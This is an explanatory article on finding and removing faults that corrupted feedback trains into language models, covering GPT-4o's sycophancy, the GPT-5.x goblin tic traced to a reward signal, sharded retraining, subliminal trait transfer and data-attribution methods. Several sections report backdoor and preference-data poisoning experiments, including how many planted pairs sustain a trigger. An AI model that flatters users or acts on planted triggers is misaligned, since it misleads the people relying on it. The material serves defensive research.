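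Users also lose something when the model they know changes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that some people complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o and felt they had lost a friend. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on February 13, 2026, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a revolt, partly over the new model's personality. Some of these users were probably attached to the agreeableness that OpenAI was trying to reduce, so a successful repair was a loss for them. Their thumbs-down votes on the new model could push later training back toward the same fault if OpenAI again gave such votes too much weight.

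### Training in separate shards

Retraining takes less computation if each example affects only a small part of the system, which is an older idea. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) presents a version called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The developer divides the data into separate shards, trains one model on each, and combines their answers by vote. Within each shard, the developer adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each new slice. To delete an example, the developer restores that shard's model to the last checkpoint before the example's slice was added and retrains it from there without the example.

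With 20 shards, deleting one example means retraining one model on a twentieth of the data, and on average only about half of that run. The savings shrink quickly as the number of examples grows. If k bad examples fall at random among S shards, the expected share of shards that need retraining is

1 − (1 − 1/S)^k

With 20 shards, the expected share that needs retraining is 5% for one bad example, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while the number of deletions is less than about three times the number of shards. The smallest poisoning attack on Anthropic's harmlessness data described earlier used about 212 pairs, which would almost certainly appear in all 20 shards.

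The speedups were measured on classifiers, not language models. With the training data split into 20 shards of 50 slices each, retraining was 4.63 times faster after 8 deletions for a model of shopping records and 2.45 times faster after 18 deletions for a model that reads house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a harder image data set, retraining was 1.36 times faster and accuracy fell by 19 points, though starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about 2 points. Bourtoule and colleagues designed the method for privacy requests, which set a stricter matching standard, and explicitly excluded poisoning.

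Sharding would suit corrupted feedback better if the corruption were concentrated in a few shards. Bourtoule and colleagues showed that a developer who can predict which data people will ask to delete can place those data so that retraining takes less computation. Similarly, a developer could keep each rating contractor's data, or each month of user votes, in its own shard, so that one bad batch would affect only one model. But a model trained on a single contractor's ratings would learn that contractor's habits in full, and a bias that all raters share would still be in every shard.

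Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues (2024) applied sharding to language models in *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They pointed out that SISA has to retrain from scratch in the worst case, when deletions hit the first slice of every shard. Their method freezes the original parameters and trains small added layers, each on a growing set of slices. If a slice turns out to be bad, the developer can switch off the layers that learned from it without retraining immediately. They tested the method on models with up to 13 billion parameters, but for ordinary fine-tuning, not preference training.

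Sharded preference training exists as a defense against poisoning. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split Anthropic's preference data into 20 shards, ran DPO on each, and had the 20 resulting models vote on every token. They did this with models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. At worst, a changed pair moves one model's vote from the leading token to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two, so a lead of at least 2k + 1 votes is safe against any k changed pairs. With 20 models, k can be at most 9. Under simple voting, the first token of the answer was provably safe against one changed pair for 86–95% of prompts, depending on the model, and against nine for 10–46%.

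The defense worked against far larger attacks than the proof covers. When Ghitu and Wicker altered 10% of the pairs to promote names such as Tesla or Starbucks, the attack succeeded in up to 49% of cases with a single model and in less than 6% with the vote. They did not then find the altered pairs and retrain the affected shards, and it seems no one has published a case of repairing a preference-trained model this way.

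Training a separate model on each shard of the data makes retraining cheaper but makes answers more expensive. *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (2024) points out that an ensemble of n models costs n times as much for every answer. In a separate test with 500 shards, Ghitu and Wicker's response time rose from 0.3 seconds to 150 seconds on a single GPU, and getting it back to 0.3 would take many GPUs working in parallel. For Olmo 3 Instruct, 20 shards could save at most 95% of a DPO run that costs about $1,550, but serving every user would cost 20 times as much. Saving a checkpoint after each stage is much cheaper, and it lets the developer repeat the whole preference stage for less than 1% of the cost of pretraining.

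## Why can a fully retrained model still have the fault?

Going back to an early checkpoint removes what the model learned from corrupted feedback, but the model can learn the same thing again during retraining. This happens if the fault has spread into data that the developer considers clean, or if the developer missed some of the corrupted examples.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI ran into the first problem when its models began mentioning goblins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly familiar with them. The company checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked it to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem especially alarming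 at the time.

The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and goblin mentions were concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. The system prompt for this personality, "Nerdy", described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many goblin mentions as the average response without it. PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* reported that goblin mentions under Nerdy rose 3,881%, or roughly fortyfold, from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

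The system prompt explained some of the whimsy, but not why it grew from one release to the next, so OpenAI looked at the training. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers with and without creature words that the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the data sets that OpenAI audited. Nobody had mislabeled anything, but a reward meant to favor a playful style also favored one particular mannerism.

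OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature words also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. As a hypothetical example, if the rate with the prompt rose from 1% to 10% of answers, the rate without it might have risen from 0.01% to 0.1%.

The habit also got into the training data, because model-written answers were reused as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples. When OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5, its next model, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

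*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a study of how habits spread beyond the context in which a model learned them, shows what such data can look like. A small model wrote answers under a prompt that described a nerdy mentor and required every answer to mention a goblin. When a user asked for the current time in Perth, the model brought up the ancient wisdom of the goblins. If a developer stores that answer without the prompt, nothing in the example ties goblins to a nerdy persona, and the next model learns to mention goblins when users ask the time.

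### Why the next model still had them

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 without any retraining. For future models, it removed the reward signal that favored goblins and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's standing prompt not to mention goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction also covers gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

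The instruction suppresses the words only where it is present. Arena, a site where people compare models, ran GPT-5.5 without it and confirmed the trend in its own traffic, according to a statement quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who want to keep the goblin references.

OpenAI began training GPT-5.5 before it knew what to repair, so the model was not strictly a failed repair. The company does not say how much of the habit came from the SFT examples and how much from the reward. But if OpenAI had only removed the reward and repeated reinforcement learning, it would have missed the SFT examples, because the new run would have started from an SFT model that had already learned from the goblin examples.

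A simple calculation shows how the loop works. Suppose a share m of the SFT examples comes from the previous model, each new model copies the rate of goblins in its SFT data, and reinforcement learning then multiplies that rate by k. From one release to the next, the rate changes by a factor of

m · k

If half the examples are model-written and the reward triples the rate, the factor is 1.5, so a rate of 1% grows to 1.5% and then 2.25% over two releases. Removing the reward lowers k from 3 to 1 and the factor to 0.5. The rate then halves with each release, to about 1.1% and then 0.6%, but does not reach zero. Filtering the SFT data as well would remove the fault at once if the filter caught every example.

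Flattery is harder to filter out than goblins because no particular word identifies it. Even with goblins, where a filter can search for a word, a ban on "frog" would have removed mostly good examples. Sycophancy can also pass from one model to another through preference pairs. It is unclear how well the filter worked even on goblins, since OpenAI's April 2026 post gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the cleanup.

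### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Even a filter that catches every mention of goblins might not be enough. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection with it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) explains the usual set-up. A "teacher" model is told to be obsessed with cats, for example, and then continues sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A "student" model trains on those numbers. The student sometimes names the cat when later asked for its favorite animal, although its training examples never mentioned cats.

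Skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers trained a teacher model to count letters and then had it answer ordinary instructions. They trained a student, built on the same model, on the teacher's answers to 11,000 of these prompts, and its letter-counting accuracy rose by 16.8 percentage points. A control student, trained on answers from a model without the letter-counting training, stayed at its original accuracy of 26.6%.

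The effect is strongest when teacher and student are closely related. Cloud and colleagues' explanation, as *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) summarizes it, is that if both start from the same parameters, training on the teacher's output moves the student in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions. This suggested that unrelated models might be immune, but the later evidence is mixed:

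- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a cat-loving OLMo teacher named cats in 1.2% of its answers, against 2.0% before training.
- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), two students trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher. The Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000.
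- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* found that transfer does not require the two models to share starting parameters, pretraining data, size or architecture. It also found the effect without LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices, which contradicts the title of the LoRA study.

Most of these tests used numbers, but ordinary language seems to carry traits between model families more readily, judging by the studies that *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reviews.

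Developers often build a successor on the same pretrained model as its predecessor, and transfer is strongest between models that share one. A developer who deletes every answer that mentions a goblin may still be training the successor on thousands of other answers from the faulty model. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that this happened with GPT-5.5. The experiments are also extreme, since all the training text came from a teacher with a strong trait, while real SFT data mix many sources. Still, if a fault is serious, it is probably safer to replace everything the faulty model wrote than only the answers in which the fault is visible. Having a model from another family write the replacements should weaken any transfer, although it may not prevent it.

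### Corrupted examples that nobody found

A retrained model can still have the fault if the developer found only some of the corrupted examples, even if no faulty model wrote any of the data and the developer restarted training from an early enough point. Goel and colleagues call repairing a model in this situation corrective unlearning. If the developer has identified a fraction α of the corrupted examples, deleting them leaves a fraction 1 − α in the training data. Goel and colleagues judge a repair by how large α has to be before the model does nearly as well on the affected inputs as one retrained with every corrupted example removed.

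Goel and colleagues assume that the examples found are a random sample of all the corrupted ones, as they would be if reviewers carefully checked a random part of the data. On that assumption, reviewers would have to check about 80% of the data to find 80% of the corrupted examples. A developer could instead use the examples already found to search for similar ones, but Goel and colleagues cite results in learning theory suggesting that this may be impossible when few examples are known and the corruption is hard to detect.

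Their experiments, published in 2024, used image classifiers trained mainly on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. In one test they planted a backdoor by adding a tiny white patch to 500 images and labeling them all "class zero". They then deleted some of the patched images and retrained from scratch. Retraining brought no improvement when they deleted less than 80% of the patched images. At 80%, 100 patched images remain, or 0.2% of the data. The trends were similar when they patched only 100 images to begin with, which suggests that fewer than 100 can sustain the backdoor.

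In another test, half of the cats were labeled as dogs and half of the dogs as cats. Here the retrained model improved steadily as a larger fraction of the wrong labels was identified.

The two tests differ in what the remaining data teach. No clean image has the patch, so every patched image in the data has the label "class zero", however many the developer deletes. Nothing contradicts the false lesson until the last few are gone. The mislabeled cats, by contrast, compete with correctly labeled ones. If half of the cats start out with the wrong label, the share of wrong labels among the remaining cats is

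(1 − α) / (2 − α)

which falls with every deletion.

| Identified fraction | Patched images left | Share of these labeled "class zero" | Share of remaining cats labeled "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 250 | 100% | 33% |
| 80% | 100 | 100% | 17% |
| 90% | 50 | 100% | 9% |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0% |

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) sorts problems with corrupted data by how much of the corruption the developer has discovered and how regular that corruption is.

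In preference data, a backdoor should behave like the patch, because every pair with the trigger phrase labels the harmful answer as preferred. Rater bias should behave more like the cats and dogs, because correctly labeled pairs counteract the errors.

The number of planted examples matters as well. If n examples are enough to sustain a backdoor and an attacker planted N, then retraining can remove it only if

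α > 1 − n/N

Suppose 250 corrupted examples are enough to cause the fault, which is the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed outside preference training. The developer would have to find more than 75% of the corrupted examples if an attacker planted 1,000, and more than 95% if the attacker planted 5,000. Planting far more examples than necessary therefore makes an attack harder to clean up, although it also makes it easier to notice.

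### How retraining can lose to a cheaper repair

A retrained model learns the backdoor again from the poisoned examples that remain in its data, so a repair that does not train on them can do better. One such method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), edits the model's parameters directly. SSD estimates how important each parameter is for the poisoned images that the developer has found (I_F) and for the training data as a whole (I_D). If I_F/I_D exceeds a threshold, SSD shrinks the parameter in proportion to that ratio. At the usual setting, a parameter that is 50 times as important for the poisoned images as for the training data as a whole shrinks to a fiftieth of its value.

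A short list of poisoned images can be enough for this, because images with the patch depend on mostly the same parameters. The undiscovered poisoned images still count toward I_D, but they are too small a part of the data to change the average much.

When Goel and colleagues tested SSD, it removed the backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified, but it lowered accuracy on unaffected images by about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes. It had no effect on the fault caused by the mislabeled cats and dogs. For the backdoor, a few parameters had ratios as high as 800, while for the mislabeling none reached 200. This suggests that the mislabeling fault is spread through the model, with no small set of parameters to shrink.

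*Potion* (Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, 2024) makes SSD less damaging. SSD sometimes mistakenly estimates I_D as close to zero for a useful parameter, which inflates the ratio and makes SSD shrink that parameter. Potion uses a steadier estimate. It also chooses the threshold automatically, lowering it until the model's agreement with the false labels on the known poisoned images falls to a fifth of its original level.

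The next table shows the average results for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 100, 500 or 1,000 poisoned images, of which 10% to 100% were identified. The score is the model's accuracy on images with the patch, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any of the poisoned images.

| Repair | Score on patched images | Change in accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.24% | 0 |
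| Full retraining without the images found | 40.68% | +0.04 points |
| SSD | 83.41% | −5.68 points |
| Potion | 93.72% | −1.41 points |

Schoepf and colleagues describe Potion as removing 93.72% of the poison, compared with 40.68% for full retraining. But the unrepaired model already scores 18.24%, partly because some of the patched images belong to class zero. Measured from that baseline, retraining closed about 27% of the gap to a clean model and Potion about 92%. Retraining's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Retraining works when the developer has found every poisoned image but does little when the developer has missed many of them. With a single poisoned image identified, Potion scored 68.01% and retraining 19.49%, hardly better than no repair. On CIFAR-10, Potion took about 11 seconds, compared with 141 for retraining.

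These results come from 2024 tests on image classifiers, and every attack used a trigger. They give no reason to expect that Potion would correct a bias among raters, and SSD's failure on the cats and dogs is a reason to doubt it. Retraining is still the better choice when the list is complete, because it doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images.

Goel and colleagues found that a method called Scrub worked well on a set of medical scans with only two possible labels, even when the list of poisoned examples was incomplete. Scrub pushes the model away from its original answers on the known poisoned examples, and with only two labels, moving away from the wrong one means moving toward the right one. A preference pair also has only two possible labels, so the result may carry over to preference data. That would favor negative fine-tuning when the list is incomplete.

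### What is known for language models

It seems no one has published the same experiment for preference-trained language models, repeating the retraining with different fractions of the corrupted data identified. Several studies come close. *RapidUn* (2025) planted backdoors in a language model and used a sample of the poisoned examples to repair it. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) repaired poisoned text summarizers by gradient ascent on the examples its detector flagged. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, report successful corrective unlearning with only 10% of the corrupted data identified, but their language-model test made Llama 2 forget particular entities rather than undo corruption. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) needs no identified examples, only the trained model and the type of corruption. It treats the corruption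 as a separate task the model has learned and subtracts its effect from the parameters.

Poisoning experiments offer indirect evidence that a retrained model can keep the fault when the developer has found only some of the planted pairs. Finding some of the pairs at random and retraining without them is nearly the same as training with fewer planted pairs. For example, finding a quarter of them would reduce their share of the data from 2% to about 1.5%. In Sanderson and colleagues' DPO experiments, a model trained with 1.5% planted pairs still gave harmful answers to 92.8% of triggered requests.

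Finding more of the corrupted pairs does help. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, the harmfulness rating was about a third lower with 0.5% of pairs poisoned at random than with 4%. Going from 4% to 0.5% corresponds to finding seven eighths of the planted pairs. This improvement looks more gradual than the sudden change in the image classifiers, though two data points are limited evidence. Which pairs the developer misses also matters, since a few influential ones can do as much harm as many random ones.

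In practice the identified fraction is usually unknown, since nobody knows how many corrupted examples there were. A developer can at least estimate how many are left by checking a random sample of the remaining data. If careful reviewers find nothing wrong in 1,000 random pairs, the share of bad pairs is probably below 0.3%, because at 0.3% the chance of missing them all would be

0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

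That result would be reassuring for a bias among raters, but it is less so for a backdoor. The DPO data for OLMo 2 7B contain 378,000 pairs, so 0.3% is still more than 1,100 pairs.

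## How can the responsible feedback be found?

Reading pairs at random is a slow way to find the bad ones. If 0.3% were bad, reviewers would read more than 300 pairs for each bad one they found. Sometimes the developer's records are enough to identify the bad pairs. If a script garbled one batch of scores, the developer can look up the pairs by batch number. Otherwise the developer needs data attribution, which ranks the training examples by their estimated contribution to the fault, so that reviewers can check the highest-ranked ones first.

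The four main kinds of method are influence functions, gradient similarity, activation differences and model judges.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the fault would change if one pair counted slightly more or less in training. It uses the slope and curvature of the loss at the point where training ended, so the model does not need to be retrained.

Let ℓᵢ be the loss on pair i, and let f be a number that measures the fault, such as the loss on a small set of pairs with trusted labels. The gradient ∇ℓᵢ lists how fast ℓᵢ changes with each of the model's parameters θ. When training has finished, the gradients of all n pairs should average to zero, because otherwise a small change in the parameters would still lower the average loss. Giving pair i an extra weight ε upsets this balance, and the parameters shift until the other pairs restore it. The size of the shift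 depends on the Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves:

shift in θ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Multiplying by the gradient of f gives the effect on the fault for each unit of extra weight:

Influence(i) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Deleting the pair corresponds to ε = −1/n, so the predicted change in f is −Influence(i)/n.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, adapted this to reward models by using the Bradley-Terry loss. The gradient for a preference pair is then

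∇ℓᵢ = −σ( r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺) ) · [ ∇r(x, y⁺) − ∇r(x, y⁻) ]

The bracketed term is the direction that raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's. The factor in front is the reward model's probability for the opposite label, so a pair tends to have more influence when the model assigns its label a low probability. For DPO, the implicit reward replaces r. If f is the loss on trusted pairs, a pair with positive influence makes the model worse on those trusted pairs.

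In the invented example from earlier, the record is 50 wins for the honest answer and 50 for the flattering one, 30 of them false. The reward model is a single number, the gap, which is 0. The loss on a recorded win for flattery has a gradient of 0.5, the loss on a trusted win for honesty has a gradient of −0.5, and the curvature of the average loss is 0.25. The influence of a recorded win for flattery is therefore

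−(−0.5) × (1/0.25) × 0.5 = 1

Deleting one of these pairs should lower the loss on the trusted pair by 1/100, or 0.01, and retraining on the remaining 99 pairs lowers it by almost exactly that much. The estimate is rougher for a large group. For all 30 false wins together, the predictions add up to 0.30, but retraining without them lowers the loss by 0.36.

The 20 genuine wins for flattery get the same score as the 30 false ones. Influence measures how a pair affects the model, not whether its label is wrong, so someone still has to read the top-ranked pairs.

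The main practical difficulty is the size of H. Min and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute, to train only 42 million parameters of a reward model based on Llama 3 8B, but H would still have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They therefore used DataInf, an approximation that needs only dot products between gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes in a way that roughly preserves those products. For 100,000 pairs, the compression took 11.1 hours and the influence scores another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression.

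Another way is to avoid writing out H. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, solved the equation (H + λI)x = ∇f for x, where λ is a small constant that keeps the equation solvable. They used the conjugate gradient method, which starts with a guess and improves it step by step. Each step needs only the product of H and a vector, which a computer can calculate without storing H. The influence of training pair i is then −x · ∇ℓᵢ.

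The formula assumes that training reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. That isn't true of language models, so only experiments can show whether the rankings are any good.

### Gradient similarity

Replacing H with the identity matrix leaves only the dot product of the two gradients, ∇f · ∇ℓᵢ. A small training step on pair i moves the parameters by −η∇ℓᵢ, where η is the step size, and so changes f by about −η times this product. If f is the loss on examples of the fault, a large positive product means that training on the pair makes those faulty answers more likely.

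Dot products favor examples with large gradients, whatever those examples teach. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, found that short answers tend to have larger gradients than long ones, so a ranking by dot product can partly be a ranking by length. The usual remedy is the cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both vectors and therefore compares only their directions. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, used the score

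η cos( ∇ℓ(target examples), ∇ℓ(training example) )

where η is the average learning rate and the target examples show the fault.

Long answers are also a problem as targets because most of the words in a harmful answer are ordinary, and their gradients can outweigh those of the few harmful words. Pan and colleagues therefore used known bad training examples as targets instead of the model's own answers. A safety classifier first picked fewer than 200 candidates from more than 41,000 training examples, and people then checked which were unsafe.

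Goodfire adapted LESS, a gradient-similarity method, to DPO for its study of OLMo 2 7B, in which the harmful requests came with a formatting instruction such as a word limit. It trained a LoRA on a random 5% of the pairs and compared each pair's DPO gradient with the gradients of 150 artificial pairs in which the harmful answer was the chosen one.

### Activation differences

As a language model processes a text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Averaging the activations over an answer's tokens gives one vector for that answer, a(x, y). Texts with similar content or style tend to have similar vectors.

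In Goodfire's main method, the first step is to find prompts on which the faulty model and an earlier checkpoint behave differently. Subtracting the vector of the earlier model's answer from that of the faulty answer, and averaging over the prompts, gives a direction that represents the fault:

b = average of [ a(x, faulty answer) − a(x, earlier answer) ]

Each preference pair also has a difference vector:

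dᵢ = a(xᵢ, y⁺) − a(xᵢ, y⁻)

The method ranks the pairs by the cosine between b and dᵢ. All the activations come from the SFT checkpoint, so the method uses the faulty model only to write answers.

In the five highest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. In the five lowest-ranked pairs, the chosen answer refused and the rejected answer complied. The ranking therefore separated pairs that reinforced the fault from pairs that counteracted it, even though the prompts were of the same kind.

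Goodfire also checked whether b represented the fault by adding it to the SFT model's activations as the model wrote answers. The model became more likely to comply with harmful requests that had a formatting instruction attached, but hardly more likely to comply with the same requests without one. DPO had produced the same pattern.

Activation differences may seem unrelated to influence functions, but Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, showed that a similar method is a rough approximation of one. They start with a direction v that represents a trait such as flattery, and measure the fault by how strongly the activations point along v. Using this as f in the influence formula gives the method they call Concept Influence. If H becomes the identity matrix and a further matrix, which links the parameters to the activations, also drops out, what remains is approximately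 proportional to

v · [ a(x, training answer) − a(x, model's own answer) ]

The projection difference is high when a training answer has more of the trait than the answer the model would have written itself. The vector filter takes even less compute because it skips the comparison with the model's own answer, but it can also flag examples that would teach the model nothing new.

Representation gradient tracing, a method from Li and colleagues, describes each example by joining an activation vector and a gradient vector end to end. The activation comes from the last token of the prompt and summarizes the request. The gradient of the loss is taken with respect to the activation at the first token of the answer, and it shows how the model's internal state would have to change to begin that answer. The method then ranks training examples by the cosine similarity between their combined vectors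 and that of a faulty answer.

The 2025 method that combines attribution with negative fine-tuning works with the nearest training examples instead.

### Model judges

The simplest approach is to have a language model read every example. Goodfire asked GPT-5-mini to rate the toxicity of both answers in each pair from 0 to 100, then ranked the pairs by the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

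Rosser and Lee used Gemini 3 Flash to score examples for a given behavior on a scale from −5 to 5. They instructed it to ignore the topic and look for patterns in the response that could encourage the behavior indirectly, such as accepting a false premise. They refined the prompt by comparing its scores for 100 examples with a stronger model's.

A judge doesn't need access to the model's parameters and can screen data before training begins. But it assesses only the text, so it can flag examples that resemble the fault and miss those that cause it in less obvious ways. For example, it would be unlikely to flag the number sequences that passed on a fondness for cats.

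For Goodfire's 378,000 pairs, the activation method cost about $30, the gradient method $320 and the judge $500. The $30 excludes the cost of searching for prompts that reveal the fault. Goodfire generated 8,000 candidate prompts and sampled 100 answers to each from both checkpoints, with and without a formatting instruction, for a total of 3.2 million answers. Only 150 prompts passed the test. The gradient method used the same 150 prompts, while the judge needed none.

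### How accurate are the rankings?

Measuring accuracy requires data in which the bad examples are known, so researchers usually plant them. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) built the *DATE-LM* benchmark to address what they saw as critical gaps in how the field evaluates attribution for language models.

Min and colleagues ran the test closest to corrupted feedback. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and swapped labels to favor longer answers in one version (6.56% of pairs) and more sycophantic answers in another (4.17%). They trained a reward model on each version and ranked the pairs by influence, using trusted pairs that favored concise answers in the first case and objective ones in the second.

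Accuracy here is AUC, the probability that a random bad pair ranks above a random good one. Guessing scores 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for methods based on distance or on the reward model's uncertainty. At the same false-alarm rate, influence functions caught more sycophantic pairs than GPT-4o (by 14.8%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (by 11.9%). Both models are now old, and they were prompted only to choose the more helpful answer.

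With an AUC of 0.711, reviewers still have a lot to read. The swapped labels, 4.17% of the total, come to about 625 pairs. If the scores of good and bad pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a cutoff that catches half of the bad pairs would also flag about 3,100 good ones, so only one flagged pair in eleven would be bad. For length, nearly one in four would be bad.

The method also found real labeling errors. Min and colleagues had reviewers check the 100 pairs from the original data that it ranked most harmful for the concise-answer test. The reviewers judged 47 mislabeled, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100. But 38 of the flagged pairs had correct labels, and the other 15 were ties.

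The trusted pairs have to resemble the training data. AUC fell to 0.620 when the pairs came from a different data set. The number of pairs mattered less, since 50 were enough for good results.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias found a weaker effect. They trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries from the TL;DR data set, without the posts being summarized. This data set has no list of known errors, so they tested the rankings by deleting pairs and retraining. Deleting the 10% ranked most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Gradient similarity did about as well as random deletion at finding harmful pairs, but better than influence functions at finding helpful ones. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that the curvature of the loss, which gradient similarity ignores, matters for distinguishing harmful pairs from merely unusual ones,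 but one small data set is not enough to establish this.

Bad examples can be found much more accurately when they are more uniform. Li and colleagues planted bad examples in ordinary SFT instruction data. In one test, 250 of 5,000 examples were harmful. In another, 250 of 5,000 began with the trigger "TY". In a third, 100 of 1,000 contained the same factual error, giving the symbol for silver as Na. The next table shows the results for Llama 2 7B, measured as the share of top-ranked examples that were bad.

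| Method | Harmful (top 250) | Backdoor (top 250) | Factual error (top 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Influence function | 10% | 6% | 35% |
| LESS | 24% | 7% | 18% |
| Representation gradient tracing | 99% | 100% | 94% |

Representation gradient tracing was also fast. In a comparison on the harmful examples, it took 0.37 hours, while LESS took 0.56 and influence functions took 20. On a model with 70 billion parameters, it took about 5 hours, and 98.5% of the 100 examples it ranked highest were harmful.

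These tests may have been easier than a real search, because the bad examples differed from the rest in their prompts as well as their answers. A method that only recognized harmful requests could have done well on the first test. The comparison did not include a judge or text search, which would have shown how much this mattered. In preference data, similar prompts can appear in both good and bad pairs, as Goodfire's highest- and lowest-ranked pairs show.

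Pan and colleagues addressed part of this problem by using gradient similarity to detect unsafe examples in a larger dataset. One test mixed 97 unsafe examples with more than 41,000 ordinary ones and 127 in which an unsafe request got a safe answer. Across their tests with unsafe requests, the method beat existing safety classifiers and another gradient-based detector by up to 7.5% on a combined measure of precision and recall.

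Judges do well when the fault is visible in the text. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones and had each method select 6,000. The judge found 97.3% of the bad examples, and a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, found 76.4%. EK-FAC, an approximate influence function, found 70.8%, activation differences found 67.6%, and random selection found 50.3%. Half of this data was bad, and risky financial advice is easy to recognize, so the judge's result is weak evidence of how well it would find a few hundred subtly biased ratings. Finding more of the bad examples also didn't guarantee a better repair. EK-FAC found more of them than activation differences did, but deleting its selection reduced the fault less.

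The methods that need less compute can also fail when bad training examples do not resemble the behavior being traced. Kowal and colleagues used four data sets, each half harmless and half bad, with the bad half made up of extreme opinions, dangerous medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. The vector filter and projection difference worked well for opinions and medical advice, where the training examples resembled the "evil" answers being traced. For mathematical mistakes, the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum does not look evil, although training on many of them can make a model behave badly in other ways. Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions on all four data sets.

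However, Concept Influence is no faster than an ordinary influence function. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and the ordinary influence function took 1,161, excluding the time to calculate the inverse Hessian. Projection difference took 142 seconds and the vector filter took 57. At those rates, 378,000 examples would take about 6 hours with the vector filter and 123 hours with Concept Influence, a gap similar to the one between Goodfire's activation and gradient methods.

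The two slow methods also gave rather different rankings, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four data sets. One answer about violent revenge also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions pointed to training examples about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence pointed to examples about crime and conspiracy theories.

A judge may not be enough, because a fault such as flattery can look harmless in any single pair. For a reward model, influence functions with a well-matched set of trusted pairs have the most direct supporting evidence. For DPO, activation differences need little compute, so they are worth trying first. It is worth running a judge as well, because the methods are likely to make different mistakes.

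### When the model wrote its own training examples

In reinforcement learning, the training examples are the policy's own answers, called rollouts. Tracing a fault back to the raters in RLHF therefore takes two steps. The first traces the policy's behavior to the rollouts that training rewarded, and the second traces the reward model's scores to the preference pairs it learned from. The method of Min and colleagues can help with the second step.

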